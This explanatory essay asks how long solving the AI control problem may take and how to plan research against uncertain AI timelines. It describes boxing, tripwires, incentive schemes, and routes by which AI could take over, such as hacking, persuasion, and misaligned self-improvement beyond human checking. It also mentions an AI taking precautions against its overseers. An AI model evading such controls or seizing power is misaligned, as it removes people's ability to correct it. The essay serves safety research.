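# How long it may take to solve the AI control problem, and how to plan research without a known deadline

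## What is the AI control problem, and what would count as solving it?

The AI control problem is how to ensure that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people do what people intend and remain open to correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he described it as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" (quoted in Agar 2016, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*). A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less capable system, about as capable as people across those tasks.

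Nobody knows how long it will take to find a solution or how soon people will need one. Much of the disagreement about what researchers should do now comes from different guesses about these two durations, but some comes from people meaning different things by a "solution", usually without noticing.

### Limiting the system or shaping its goals

Bostrom starts from an old difficulty in economics, the principal-agent problem. For example, a buyer with no time to look at houses hires an agent to do it. The agent mostly wants the fee, and the buyer can't check how many houses the agent really saw. According to a summary of Bostrom's chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), building a superintelligence raises this difficulty twice. The project's sponsors have to rely on their engineers, which is a familiar problem. The engineers then have to rely on the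 machine, which is the control problem. Bostrom's answers to it fall into two groups.

Capability control limits what the system can do. Boxing restricts its contact with the world to a few channels. A physical box might be a container inside a Faraday cage, which blocks the radio signals a computer could in principle send using its own circuits. An informational box limits what the system can communicate, at the extreme to "yes" or "no" on a terminal. Stunting means running the system on slow hardware or giving it little memory or restricted data. Tripwires shut the project down when they detect an escape attempt, a sudden gain in ability or a change in how the system represents its goals.

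Incentive methods place an AI system in an environment where cooperating serves its goals. Bostrom gives an example in which the system's goal is to collect secret strings of numbers, which its makers hand over one at a time. The first string is worth 99% of all the reward the system can ever get, and the second 99% of what remains. After two strings the system has 99.99%, so it has almost nothing to gain from a long-range plot to secure more. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, and cooperating carries less than 1%, a system that maximises reward will cooperate. Bostrom still doubts that this would be enough. The system might conclude that the people rewarding it are unreliable and take precautions against them, and those people might be unable to tell whether its work is any good.

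Motivation selection, the part of the control problem that people now usually call alignment, shapes an AI system's goals. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists Bostrom's four versions. Direct specification writes the goals or rules out explicitly. Domesticity gives the system only modest aims. Indirect normativity specifies a process by which the system works out what people value, instead of giving it a finished list. Augmentation starts from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent.

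Only one of these families looks like a lasting answer. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, pointed out in *Superintelligence 13* that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a superintelligence. Someone less careful can build an unconstrained one in the meantime, so the effect is much like that of slowing AI research down: it buys time to look for something better. Grace also thought this might be too gloomy, since a constrained system could still do useful work and help people reach a more stable position. That possibility has become much more important since 2014. (The phrase "AI control" now also names a narrower research programme, associated with the organisation Redwood Research, which tries to deny an AI system any option of causing a catastrophe whatever its motives; the control problem is the wider question.)

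### How timing entered the argument

Bostrom holds that either kind of safeguard has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, which gives the control problem a deadline. After that, the system could have a decisive advantage over everyone, and there might be no way to constrain it.

In an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom supplied the other half of the argument by writing that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If he is right, waiting for clear signs that superintelligence is imminent would leave no time to start a research programme.

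*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about the control problem, which its publisher also released separately as Bostrom (2014), *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl egg and raise an owl to help with the nests. One bird suggests learning to tame owls first. The elder replies that finding an egg is hard enough, so they should begin there. Two or three sparrows stay behind and work on taming anyway, with no owl to practise on and no idea when the others will be back.

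Bostrom made the same case in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. Making a superintelligence is hard, and making a safe one involves an additional challenge. A group that solves only the first problem still ends up with a superintelligence, so an unsafe one will probably arrive first unless work on safety has a head start. Bostrom urged researchers to solve as much of the control problem as they could in advance, though he granted that some parts may have to wait until they know the system's architecture.

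The book's last chapter turns this into a rule for choosing research. According to Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 29*, Bostrom thinks of a discovery as making information available earlier. An earlier answer makes little difference for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but it could make nearly all the difference for the control problem, so problems of that kind should come first. Oxford's submission to REF, the British government's assessment of university research, credits the book and related work at the university with making AI safety a focus for philanthropic funding. Oxford had an interest in claiming this influence, but the timing question did become a standard one after 2014.

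Not everybody accepted it. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, told an interviewer that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies two claims. The first, that the danger is perhaps hundreds of years off, now looks wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Singh 2026, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*). The second, that nobody can do productive work on a problem whose form is still unknown, is harder to dismiss, and Bostrom partly concedes it in his remark about architecture.

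Agar, also a philosopher, raised a different objection. Some unsolved problems, such as making a better car battery, have solutions whose source we can roughly foresee, while others are like fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. Agar puts the control problem in the first group, on the grounds that progress in AI will supply the solution, and concludes that any delay to AI delays the solution too. This gives a reason to expect a solution eventually. But a better battery can arrive five years late without much harm, whereas Bostrom worries about whether a control solution will arrive before the AI it is needed for. Agar replies that machines will gain the capacity to form and carry out plans gradually, which should leave people time to respond. The point that the solution may depend on AI progress is still a good one, and it affects how the two durations relate.

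### Putting the two durations together

The deadline is the arrival date of the first AI system that people could not correct if its goals were wrong. The solution time is how long it will take, from now, to find and apply a solution good enough for that system. People often discuss one without the other, but neither is very useful alone. For example, a solution that takes twenty years would arrive in time if the deadline is forty years away, but not if it is ten.

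Since both are uncertain, the relation between them has to run through probabilities. For each possible deadline, take the chance that it is the real one and multiply by the chance of having a solution by then. Adding up the results gives the overall chance of success:

P(success) = Σ P(deadline = d) × P(solution by d, given deadline = d), summed over every possible deadline d

Here is the sum with three possible deadlines. All the figures are invented.

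| Deadline | Chance that this is the deadline | Chance of a solution by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years from now | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| 15 years from now | 35% | 40% | 14% |
| 30 years from now | 25% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 35.5% |

So the chance of success in this made-up case is a little over one in three. A planner who used the average of the three deadlines, just under 15 years, would get about 40% from the middle row, which is somewhat too high.

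The words "given deadline = d" are needed because of Agar's point. If the deadline turns out to be five years away, that is probably because AI research went fast, which would also have given researchers more capable models to study and work with. Their chance of a solution by year five is then better than if AI had moved slowly. But fast progress may also lower that chance, because companies may be racing and have little patience for safety work. An estimate of the solution time that ignores the deadline can therefore be wrong.

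### What "solved" could mean

People disagree about what would count as a solution, although the third column of the table relies on their agreeing. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is the most careful attempt to answer this question. Carlsmith says "alignment" but leaves open how much of a system's safety comes from its motives and how much from limits on its options, so his subject is close to the whole control problem.

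Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people meet four conditions. They have avoided a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. They have gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence. They have also built superintelligent agents and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. People might also escape disaster without solving the problem. They might *avoid* it by not building such agents, which is the present situation, or *handle* it by building them but using them only for a narrow range of tasks, such as mathematical research, or only under very tight restrictions.

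This definition is fairly modest. It requires safety with a system that only just qualifies as superintelligent, and it doesn't cover the next one. Other people have much stronger or much weaker standards in mind, and three of these would take very different amounts of time to meet.

The strictest standard for solving the control problem is a proof that holds for every system, however capable. The closest item in Carlsmith's list is "safety at all scales", specifically the version that requires the same techniques to work all the way up to the most powerful agents anyone could build. The argument for this standard is that if nobody can contain or correct a superintelligence, and if slightly wrong goals lead to a future with nothing of value in it, then people have to get everything right beforehand. Carlsmith doubts most of these premises, and thinks people today should aim to get help from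 the first safe superintelligence rather than try to foresee every difficulty of building the most powerful possible minds. Meeting the strict standard would finish the work, but it would take the longest because partial results don't count, and the work may never end if, as some writers argue, no such proof exists.

The other end of the range is a method that works for the next generation of models. The large AI companies operate in close to this way, and the optimism of early 2026 rested largely on this approach. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, on improving safeguards step by step along with the models. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and left a safety job, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso argues that progress has been smooth and new models are very expensive, so no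 single model will leap far enough ahead to take over, and people can fail many times and learn from it.

By this standard, solving the problem takes only about as long as the gap between one model and the next, but it has to be solved again for every release. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each new method has a 95% chance of working. The chance that ten in a row all work is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Garriga-Alonso could fairly answer that most of the failures would be harmless, because people would catch and repair them. But they can do so only while they can still correct the model that failed. The deadline is defined as the point when they no longer can, and evidence from correctable models may be a poor guide to what happens after it. Leike describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", since the models are not really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at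 Redwood Research, expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once they are. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026, as Singh reports, that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree somewhat about the facts, but they are also answering different questions.

The remaining standard is a solution good enough to let AI systems continue the work. Carlsmith sees a case for treating this as an earlier milestone, reached when people can safely get help from systems that are short of superintelligence but capable enough to radically improve the safety situation. Carlsmith discusses using AI labour for alignment research in a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Pachocki has suggested something similar, with automated researchers working on alignment while people stay involved. People could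 finish their part of the work much sooner under this standard than if they had to solve the problem for a superintelligence, because they would only have to make sure that a system near their own level was safe.

However, handing the research over to AI systems can only help if they become capable enough to do it while people can still correct them. Otherwise, the handover comes after the deadline and achieves nothing. Even if it happens in time, the AI systems still have to finish the rest of the work before a more dangerous system arrives.

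The choice of standard can affect the total more than anything else in the calculation. With the same three invented deadlines and their probabilities, if a proof for every system has a 0%, 5% and 20% chance of existing by each deadline, the total drops from 35.5% to under 7%. If the chances of reaching a safe handover by those dates are instead 30%, 60% and 80%, the total rises to 53%, but that is only the chance of reaching the handover. If the AI systems then finished in time in four cases out of five, the chance of success would be about 42%. The next-generation standard does not fit the table because it has no single finishing date.

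Carlsmith adds a complication that applies to any of these standards. One developer could solve the problem and the world could still lose control soon afterwards, because a dangerous system was already loose, or because less careful competitors held most of the power and would not accept the extra burden of the safe method. Carlsmith leaves this possibility out of the definition of solving the problem to focus on the technical questions. But an estimate of the solution time has to include the time needed to reduce that burden enough, and get the method to enough developers, that the first system nobody could correct is one that uses it.

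## By when would a solution be needed?

The deadline is the arrival of the first AI system that people could not correct, but hardly anyone forecasts that directly. Forecasters usually ask when AI will be able to do certain kinds of work. Their dates differ partly because they have different kinds of work in mind, and it often takes a further argument to show that an AI able to do that work could no longer be corrected.

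### Which event sets the deadline

The most precise milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and later updates define them roughly as follows.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company building AGI would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
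| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

These milestones all concern work. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, forecasts when AI will be capable of taking over the world and will have doubled the pace of science and technology. This is closer to the deadline itself, and Ord called it "the deadline for alignment" in an interview with Wiblin (2026). Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback and now leads the Alignment Research Center, forecasts the takeover itself. He means a world where AI systems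 pursuing their own goals run things as humans do today, and where anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

An AI system might be able to take power well before it counts as superintelligent, because doing so doesn't require beating experts at everything. Christiano lists hacking, persuasion, new weapons and control of robots among AI's possible advantages, and being very good at a few of these might be enough. There could also soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people.

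People could also lose the ability to correct AI while they can still switch it off. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has subtly wrong goals, and its company uses it to design the next model, which then designs the one after that (recursive self-improvement). People may no longer understand the research well enough to notice that something is wrong. BetaKit (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow soon, so that they will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, says that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one for self-improvement would put people in an extremely bad position. If the forecast is right, a solution is needed by around the time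 that researcher arrives, however long superintelligence then takes.

Some safeguards may have to be ready even earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in May 2026. It objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully (METR, 2026). Each model would then arrive sooner than the last, and people would have less time to check it. Anthropic does have a threshold for this, set at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez).

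The deadline could also fall later than a milestone. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant new graduate who still lacks the experience to run a large company. It might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. This lag is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than the technology. It is a weaker reason to expect a takeover to come later, because cyberattacks don't require business experience, and Christiano says current systems are already adept at complex ones.

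### One forecast, several dates

A forecast of this kind assigns probabilities to future years, and the distribution is usually skewed. A future milestone can't come earlier than today, but it could come many decades from now, so the probability is concentrated in the near future and declines slowly after that. The peak, which is the most likely single year, comes before the median, the date by which the odds are even, because so much of the total probability lies in the long tail of later years.

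Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, gives as an example a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, of when AI will be as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. He gave a 10% chance by 2027, a 50% chance by 2030, and a 90% chance by some date after 2050.

So the same forecast could support a deadline of 2027, 2028 or 2030. Someone who will accept a one in ten chance of being late has to finish by 2027. Someone who aims for the median has an even chance of being late. The peak is the worst guide of the three, since it only identifies the year with the most probability and leaves open how much has already gone by. (Ord would have planners prepare for the whole range.)

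Forecasts can have a long tail of late dates. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The 90% date is about 40 years after the median, which is about two and a half years after the 10% date.

Confusion between these dates has misled the public. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, but the team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, suggested treating it as an 80th percentile fast scenario. When the group published later dates that December, newspapers such as the Independent, in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, reported that the forecast had slipped from 2027 into the 2030s. The group replied in *Clarifying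 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles had compared an old most likely year with new results from median settings, and had attributed to Kokotajlo dates that came from Lifland's settings. The group's forecasts had moved later, but by less than these articles implied.

### From decades to years

When Ord wrote about the timing of AI safety work in 2014, he cited a survey of 170 experts. Their median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted wait for AGI later fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period, according to a graph that Ord reproduces.

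Individual forecasters' estimates moved just as far. According to the group's own record, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He had at first discounted short forecasts because people who go into AI tend to favour them, but then found that progress on two standard tests had been much faster than he and other forecasters predicted.

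The dates given in surveys of academics moved less, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. These answers are hard to reconcile, and the AI Futures Project concludes that most experts have not thought much about the subject.

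A few people have hardly changed their forecasts. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He estimated how much computing the human brain does and when computers would match it. His forecast now looks impressive, although Hans Moravec used the same approach in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010.

### Later, then earlier

Wiblin recounts that forecasts generally became shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and longer again in the second half of the year. The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed similarly, and it publishes dates and reasons with every update, so readers can check the reasons. Its two main forecasters' medians for top-expert-dominating AI are below. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the group said only that they had changed by about a year and a half.

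| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | same range |

The dates moved later at the turn of the year mainly because the group replaced its model in December 2025, not because of events. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. If the shift is taken as five years, about two of them came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns, meaning that each further gain in software takes more research than the last, and it contained a bug. The remaining years came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, from counting the computing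 power that experiments use, and from revised settings.

Forecasts were moving earlier by April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because a new Claude model had impressed him.

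The August update, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method simple enough to work through by hand. Let the uplift be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, thought that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every 5 months. It then has to grow from 1 to 19:

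months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

That gives May 2028, but nobody knows the inputs well. A METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. METR thought its own figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by a year, to May 2029. Keeping the uplift at 2 but using the 3.5-month doubling time that the group got from the employee surveys brings it forward to November 2027. After weighing this method with others, Kokotajlo gave an overall median of November 2027, and Brendan Halstead gave January 2029.

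All of these August dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the real dates later. The group had not been clear about this assumption before, so the updates are not perfectly comparable.

### METR's estimate and the November revision

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on 5 November. According to its central estimate, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

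The main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish is a combined score across many benchmarks, including scores for models Anthropic has not released. Since October 2025 this score has grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from using AI to do the research.

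Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

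They reached these dates in several ways. Continuing the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Running the full model and keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if they also have to match a slower pace in May 2026. The agreement between these dates gives limited reassurance, because most of the methods start from information about one company, much of it supplied by that company.

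METR's estimate also has weaknesses, most of which METR points out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's team had some disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

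The biggest difficulty for outsiders is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

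Some evidence from outside the company supports this. In April, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. However, Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, and METR also thinks that causes other than AI doing research played a large part in late 2025. It therefore seems fairly certain that progress has sped up, but much less certain how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing research, and the forecasts for 2027 are sensitive to that. Mowshowitz, who thinks people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

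In December 2025 the group moved its forecast dates later by years, and by November 2026 it had moved them earlier by at least as much. The December change came mostly from fixing a model and the November change mostly from new evidence, which is a reason to give the November dates more weight. But when forecasters observe something they had given less than a 4% chance, either the observation is inaccurate or their forecast was too confident. Lifland and colleagues have not worked out where their model went wrong. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026 alone, which is longer than he now expects to wait for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

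### Other forecasts from 2026

Earlier in 2026, before METR's report came out, the Metaculus median for a "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for a general AI system under a stricter definition was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Forecasters expected superintelligence 28 months after the weakly general system, with a range from 8 months to almost 10 years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, which would put superintelligence ten months before the general AI system under the stricter definition. Medians of skewed forecasts don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the question about the gap, but the inconsistency is a reason not to read much into any single date.

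Two of DeepMind's founders have given forecasts at the early end of the range. According to Digg, Shane Legg in November 2026 put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Neither was forecasting AI that could take power.

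Christiano discussed the timing of an AI takeover in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in November 2026. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with much of that risk towards the end of the period but some within the next 6 to 12 months. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50%. He hopes the real figure is much lower, since he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast, and he wants development to slow down. He admits that he has no quantitative model behind these numbers. His argument is partly an analogy with mathematics, where he says AI produced more advances in October than the previous decade had. He argues that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for its experiments, but is similar enough that the same thing could happen there.

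A takeover requires an AI system that both can take power and tries to. The chance that the deadline passes within three years is therefore at least as high as the chance of a takeover in that time, and higher if some systems that could take power have acceptable goals. Anyone who accepts Christiano's view of the risk must be even more pessimistic about the deadline.

Ord's forecast is far wider. His median for AI able to take over is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He argues that informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast is assuming nearly all the others are wrong, and many of those others have wide forecasts themselves. When he spoke to Wiblin in July 2026, he could not rule out nine months. METR's report came out after that and ought to move some of his probability earlier, but it resolves only part of his doubt. Ord's main uncertainty is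 whether advanced AI needs only a long series of small improvements, which current models may be able to make, or also rare creative ideas of a kind they had not yet shown. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which is much better evidence about small improvements than about creative ideas.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace at which people and organisations change will determine how soon AI transforms society. If an AI system can take power only after institutions depend on it, slow adoption pushes the deadline back, perhaps by many years. Slow adoption does much less to delay a danger that starts inside an AI company, because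 the company can use its newest model for its own research before anyone else has seen it.

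## How can the time to solve a problem of unknown difficulty be estimated?

People can estimate how long the AI control problem will take to solve by guessing a very wide range for the amount of work a solution might take, working out what probabilities follow, and converting the work into years. They have to guess because nobody can measure how much of the problem is finished, and no earlier problem is similar enough to show how much work this one will take. Forecasters of AI progress, by contrast, can extend trends such as the length of coding task that models can complete.

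### Starting from ignorance

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a simple way to estimate how long such a problem will take. It is meant for problems that people need to solve only once and that don't belong to a family of similar tasks. Examples include fusion power and writing down a concrete description of human values, which some approaches to the control problem would require. The method isn't meant for tasks like proofreading a book, where anyone who has done a few pages can estimate the rest.

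The model gives each problem a difficulty, D, which is the total work needed to solve it, and assumes that there is no partial solution before the work reaches D. Nobody knows D beforehand, and for some problems nobody knows even its order of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt counts a problem as this uncertain if no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, seems more than 30% likely to contain D, though the 30% threshold can be adjusted. A researcher-year is the work one researcher does in a year.

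Now put difficulty on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold range has the same width. The beliefs of someone this ignorant will form a broad, smooth hump on that scale. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box running from x, the smallest amount of work that could plausibly be enough, to y, the largest. The box is crude, but in the middle of the range it is never wrong by much more than a factor of two. Difficulty is then "log-uniform", which means that each doubling of total effort is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is the fraction of the box they have covered:

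P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose they have already spent z without success. They can cut off the part of the box below z and rescale the rest so that it adds up to 100%. The chance of success by some later total, z′, becomes:

P(solved by z′, given failure up to z) = ln(z′/z) ÷ ln(y/z)

Once people have put in more work than the easiest plausible solution would have needed, their earlier opinion about that minimum, the lower bound x, no longer affects the estimate.

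As an invented example, suppose the control problem needs between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and researchers have spent 5,000 without solving it. (This range is slightly too narrow for the 30% test, because each of its three tenfold steps has a 33% chance.) If researchers doubled the total to 10,000, the chance that they would solve the problem by then is ln(2) ÷ ln(200), or 13%. By 50,000, it is ln(10) ÷ ln(200), or 43%.

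### From work to years

A field that stays at 1,000 people needs 5 years to go from 5,000 researcher-years to 10,000, and 45 years to reach 50,000. A field that starts at 1,000 people and doubles every two years gets there much sooner. The work it does in t years is:

work = 1,000 × (2 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/2) − 1)

Setting this equal to 5,000 gives about 3 years, and 45,000 gives about 8. Growth shortens the first wait by about two-fifths and the second by more than four-fifths. The calculation assumes that one person's year of work is worth the same however many others are working, which is doubtful for a field that would have about 16,000 people by the end of the longer wait.

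The starting point of 1,000 can be compared with a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which Parmy Olson reports in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. All but xAI objected that this was too low, though none would give its own figure. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own staff left out many people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. But Glass.ai also counted some people whose work has little to do with the control problem, such as those trying to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health.

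Outside those companies, safety researchers also work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. In 2025 the organisations known for AI safety had about 600 full-time technical researchers, twice as many as in 2022, and roughly 500 more people working on policy and related subjects. That total leaves out academics who do safety research under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. So 1,000 technical researchers is a reasonable rough estimate for late 2026, though perhaps a low one.

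Doubling every two years is optimistic. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, doubling roughly every three and a half years. At that rate, a field of 1,000 people would need about 3.5 years to reach a total of 10,000 researcher-years and about 12 to reach 50,000. If the field grew steadily at the same rate to 600 people, its total up to 2025 was roughly 600 ÷ 0.19, or a little over 3,000 researcher-years. The invented figure of 5,000 is therefore about the right size.

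Much of that work was about making current models behave well, and some of it may contribute nothing to controlling a superintelligence. Suppose only a fifth of it counts, and only a fifth of future work will. The same two periods of work would then raise the useful total from 1,000 to 2,000 and 10,000 respectively, and the chances would fall from 13% to 10% for the first and from 43% to 33% for the second. They fall by less than one might expect because, in this model, they depend on how many times the total doubles.

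### A model without an upper limit

The box awkwardly makes success certain at y. A Pareto distribution avoids this by letting the probability decline for ever. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already proposed one for a different question, which was when researchers will have a clear idea of how much progress is still needed to reach AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New Paper* (2013), compares this to predicting when an aeroplane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off.

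One argument for this distribution is about units. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem has no reason to treat days differently from decades, so their beliefs should have the same shape in either unit. That leads to a power law. After z units of work without success, the chance that the problem is still unsolved at z′ is:

P(unsolved at z′, given failure up to z) = (z/z′)^α

The estimate depends on α, which is larger for problems that tend to be solved sooner. Cotton-Barratt doubts that anyone can work out α from first principles, and suggests estimating it from problems already solved. He also thinks most people will find it easier to name an upper bound than to pick a value for α.

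Fallenstein and Mennen relate their model to Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance of success after a run of failures. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2). If each researcher-year counts as one attempt, this is almost the same as setting α to 1. In the example, the chance that the problem is solved would then be 50% by 10,000 researcher-years and 90% by 50,000. But the rule would also have given the first researcher-year an even chance of solving the control problem, which is implausibly high, so a sensible α is much smaller.

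With α set to 0.19, the Pareto model and the box give the same chance of solving the problem in the next unit of work. The Pareto model gives a 12% chance of a solution by 10,000 units and 35% by 50,000, compared with the box's 13% and 43%. By 1,000,000 units, the box gives a 100% chance, but the Pareto model still leaves a 37% chance that the problem is unsolved. The choice between the models matters little for a deadline a few years away but a lot for a distant one.

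### How long mathematical conjectures last

Mathematics has many hard, one-off problems with known dates. In 2014, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gathered conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved each one. It updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a short page by Bergal, reports the results.

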